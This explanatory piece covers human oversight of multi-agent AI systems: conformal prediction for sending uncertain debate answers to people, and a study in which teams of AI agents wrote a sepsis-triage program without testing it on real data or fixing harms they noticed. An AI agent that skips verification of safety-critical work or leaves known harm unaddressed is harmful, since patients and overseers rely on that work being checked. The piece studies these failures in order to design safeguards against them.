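Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to decide when a system should act and when it should call in a person. The name has no connection with conformity. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. In each of four rounds, every agent gave a probability for each option, and the system averaged the agents' probabilities.

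To calibrate the system, the researchers run debates on questions with known answers and record one minus the average probability the group assigned to the right answer. A high value means the group thought the right answer was unlikely. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest value. If a new question is of the same kind, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it falls at or below the cut-off at least 95% of the time.

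Suppose the cut-off is 0.9. For each new question, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 10%. If the probabilities are 94%, 4% and 2%, one option remains and the system gives it as the answer. If they are 80%, 15% and 5%, two remain and a person chooses between them. If no option reaches 10%, a person reviews the whole question.

The method guarantees coverage, meaning that the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, as they are when both are random draws from the same pool. A hospital that calibrated on one group of patients and then admitted a very different one would lose the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option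 remains.

Coverage is an average over all questions, including those that go to a person, so 95% coverage doesn't guarantee that 95% of the automatic answers are right. For example, out of 1,000 questions, 50 may have sets that miss the right answer. If the system acts alone on 400 questions, all 50 misses could be among them, and only 87.5% of its answers would then be right.

The experiments show how often such a safeguard is needed. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects, and 469 of those disputes (23.9%) ended in wrong consensus. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Including questions on which the agents were unanimous and wrong from the start, 586 questions had a wrong consensus after the last round.

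The sets flagged 480 of these by keeping more than one option, but they also flagged 31.9% of the correct consensuses. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts and treats every unflagged consensus as a pass.

| Subject | Consensus wrong | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 14.6% | 81.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
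| Chemistry | 11.3% | 82.5% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Law | 32.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 22% |

A pass cuts the error rate to about a quarter in chemistry but changes it little in mathematics. In law, the system flags almost everything, and four of the 18 consensuses that pass are wrong. An operator who quoted only the overall figure of 4.3% would give lawyers far too much confidence.

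Wang and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, which accepts an answer only if its average probability is at least 95%, and it did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and 26.8% of the right ones, and 4.6% of those that passed were wrong. This strongly supports using a single number as a screening tool. The score uses the agents' stated confidence, which a vote count discards. The conformal sets add a coverage guarantee and give the reviewer a short list of options.

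Debate can make calibration harder under a stricter guarantee. With a target of 99%, the sets for law questions grew from an average of 8.6 options before the debate to 9.2 after it, out of at most ten. Wang and colleagues explain that agents become more certain as they debate, even when they are wrong. In the worst cases, the right answer then gets almost no probability, so the system has to keep nearly every option to include it.

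### Work that nobody checked

Conformal sets still depend on what the agents say they believe. A group can also fail because nobody tests its work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning AI Teams* when they compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

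No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of those at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

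Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any saw that it was failing patients, and whether any tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in the Mythos Preview teams than with a single agent. Across five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these behaviours. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Missing checks therefore seem to explain most of the gap in the sepsis task but little of it in the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that missing checks caused the gap.

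Srinivasan and colleagues did not calculate any opinion scores, but such scores probably would not have caught this failure. The programmers in the basic team didn't message each other or vote, so there was nothing from which to calculate an agreement rate. In a team that does talk, every agent could sincerely agree that its own part is finished while no agent runs the whole program.

An operator can look for the missing test directly in the logs, but warnings by themselves are not a sign of care. Among sepsis runs with the same record of testing and attempted fixes, those in which an agent noticed harm did about 18 points worse. An attempted fix was associated with a gain of about 36 points.

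The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. All the teams used Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

### Evidence from systems in use

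None of these studies validates its measures on a system in live use. Pitre and colleagues simulated senators and city-planning stakeholders, Yang ran groups of six to ten agents, and Srinivasan and colleagues used synthetic patient records. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the bank HSBC, used public exam questions.

The closest case with human participants is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for people who disagree and revises them after feedback. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner objects that this preference shows only that the statements were acceptable. Participants may have worked through each other's reasons, or the system may have found wording that nobody minded. Here too, a single measure of people's preference for a statement serves as a proxy for the quality of the deliberation behind it.

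An operator could start to fill this gap by having experts review a random sample of the discussions that pass. If they find no flaws in 300 of them, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing discussions have a flaw the experts would recognise. If they find one flaw, they need to review about 475 in total for the same confidence.
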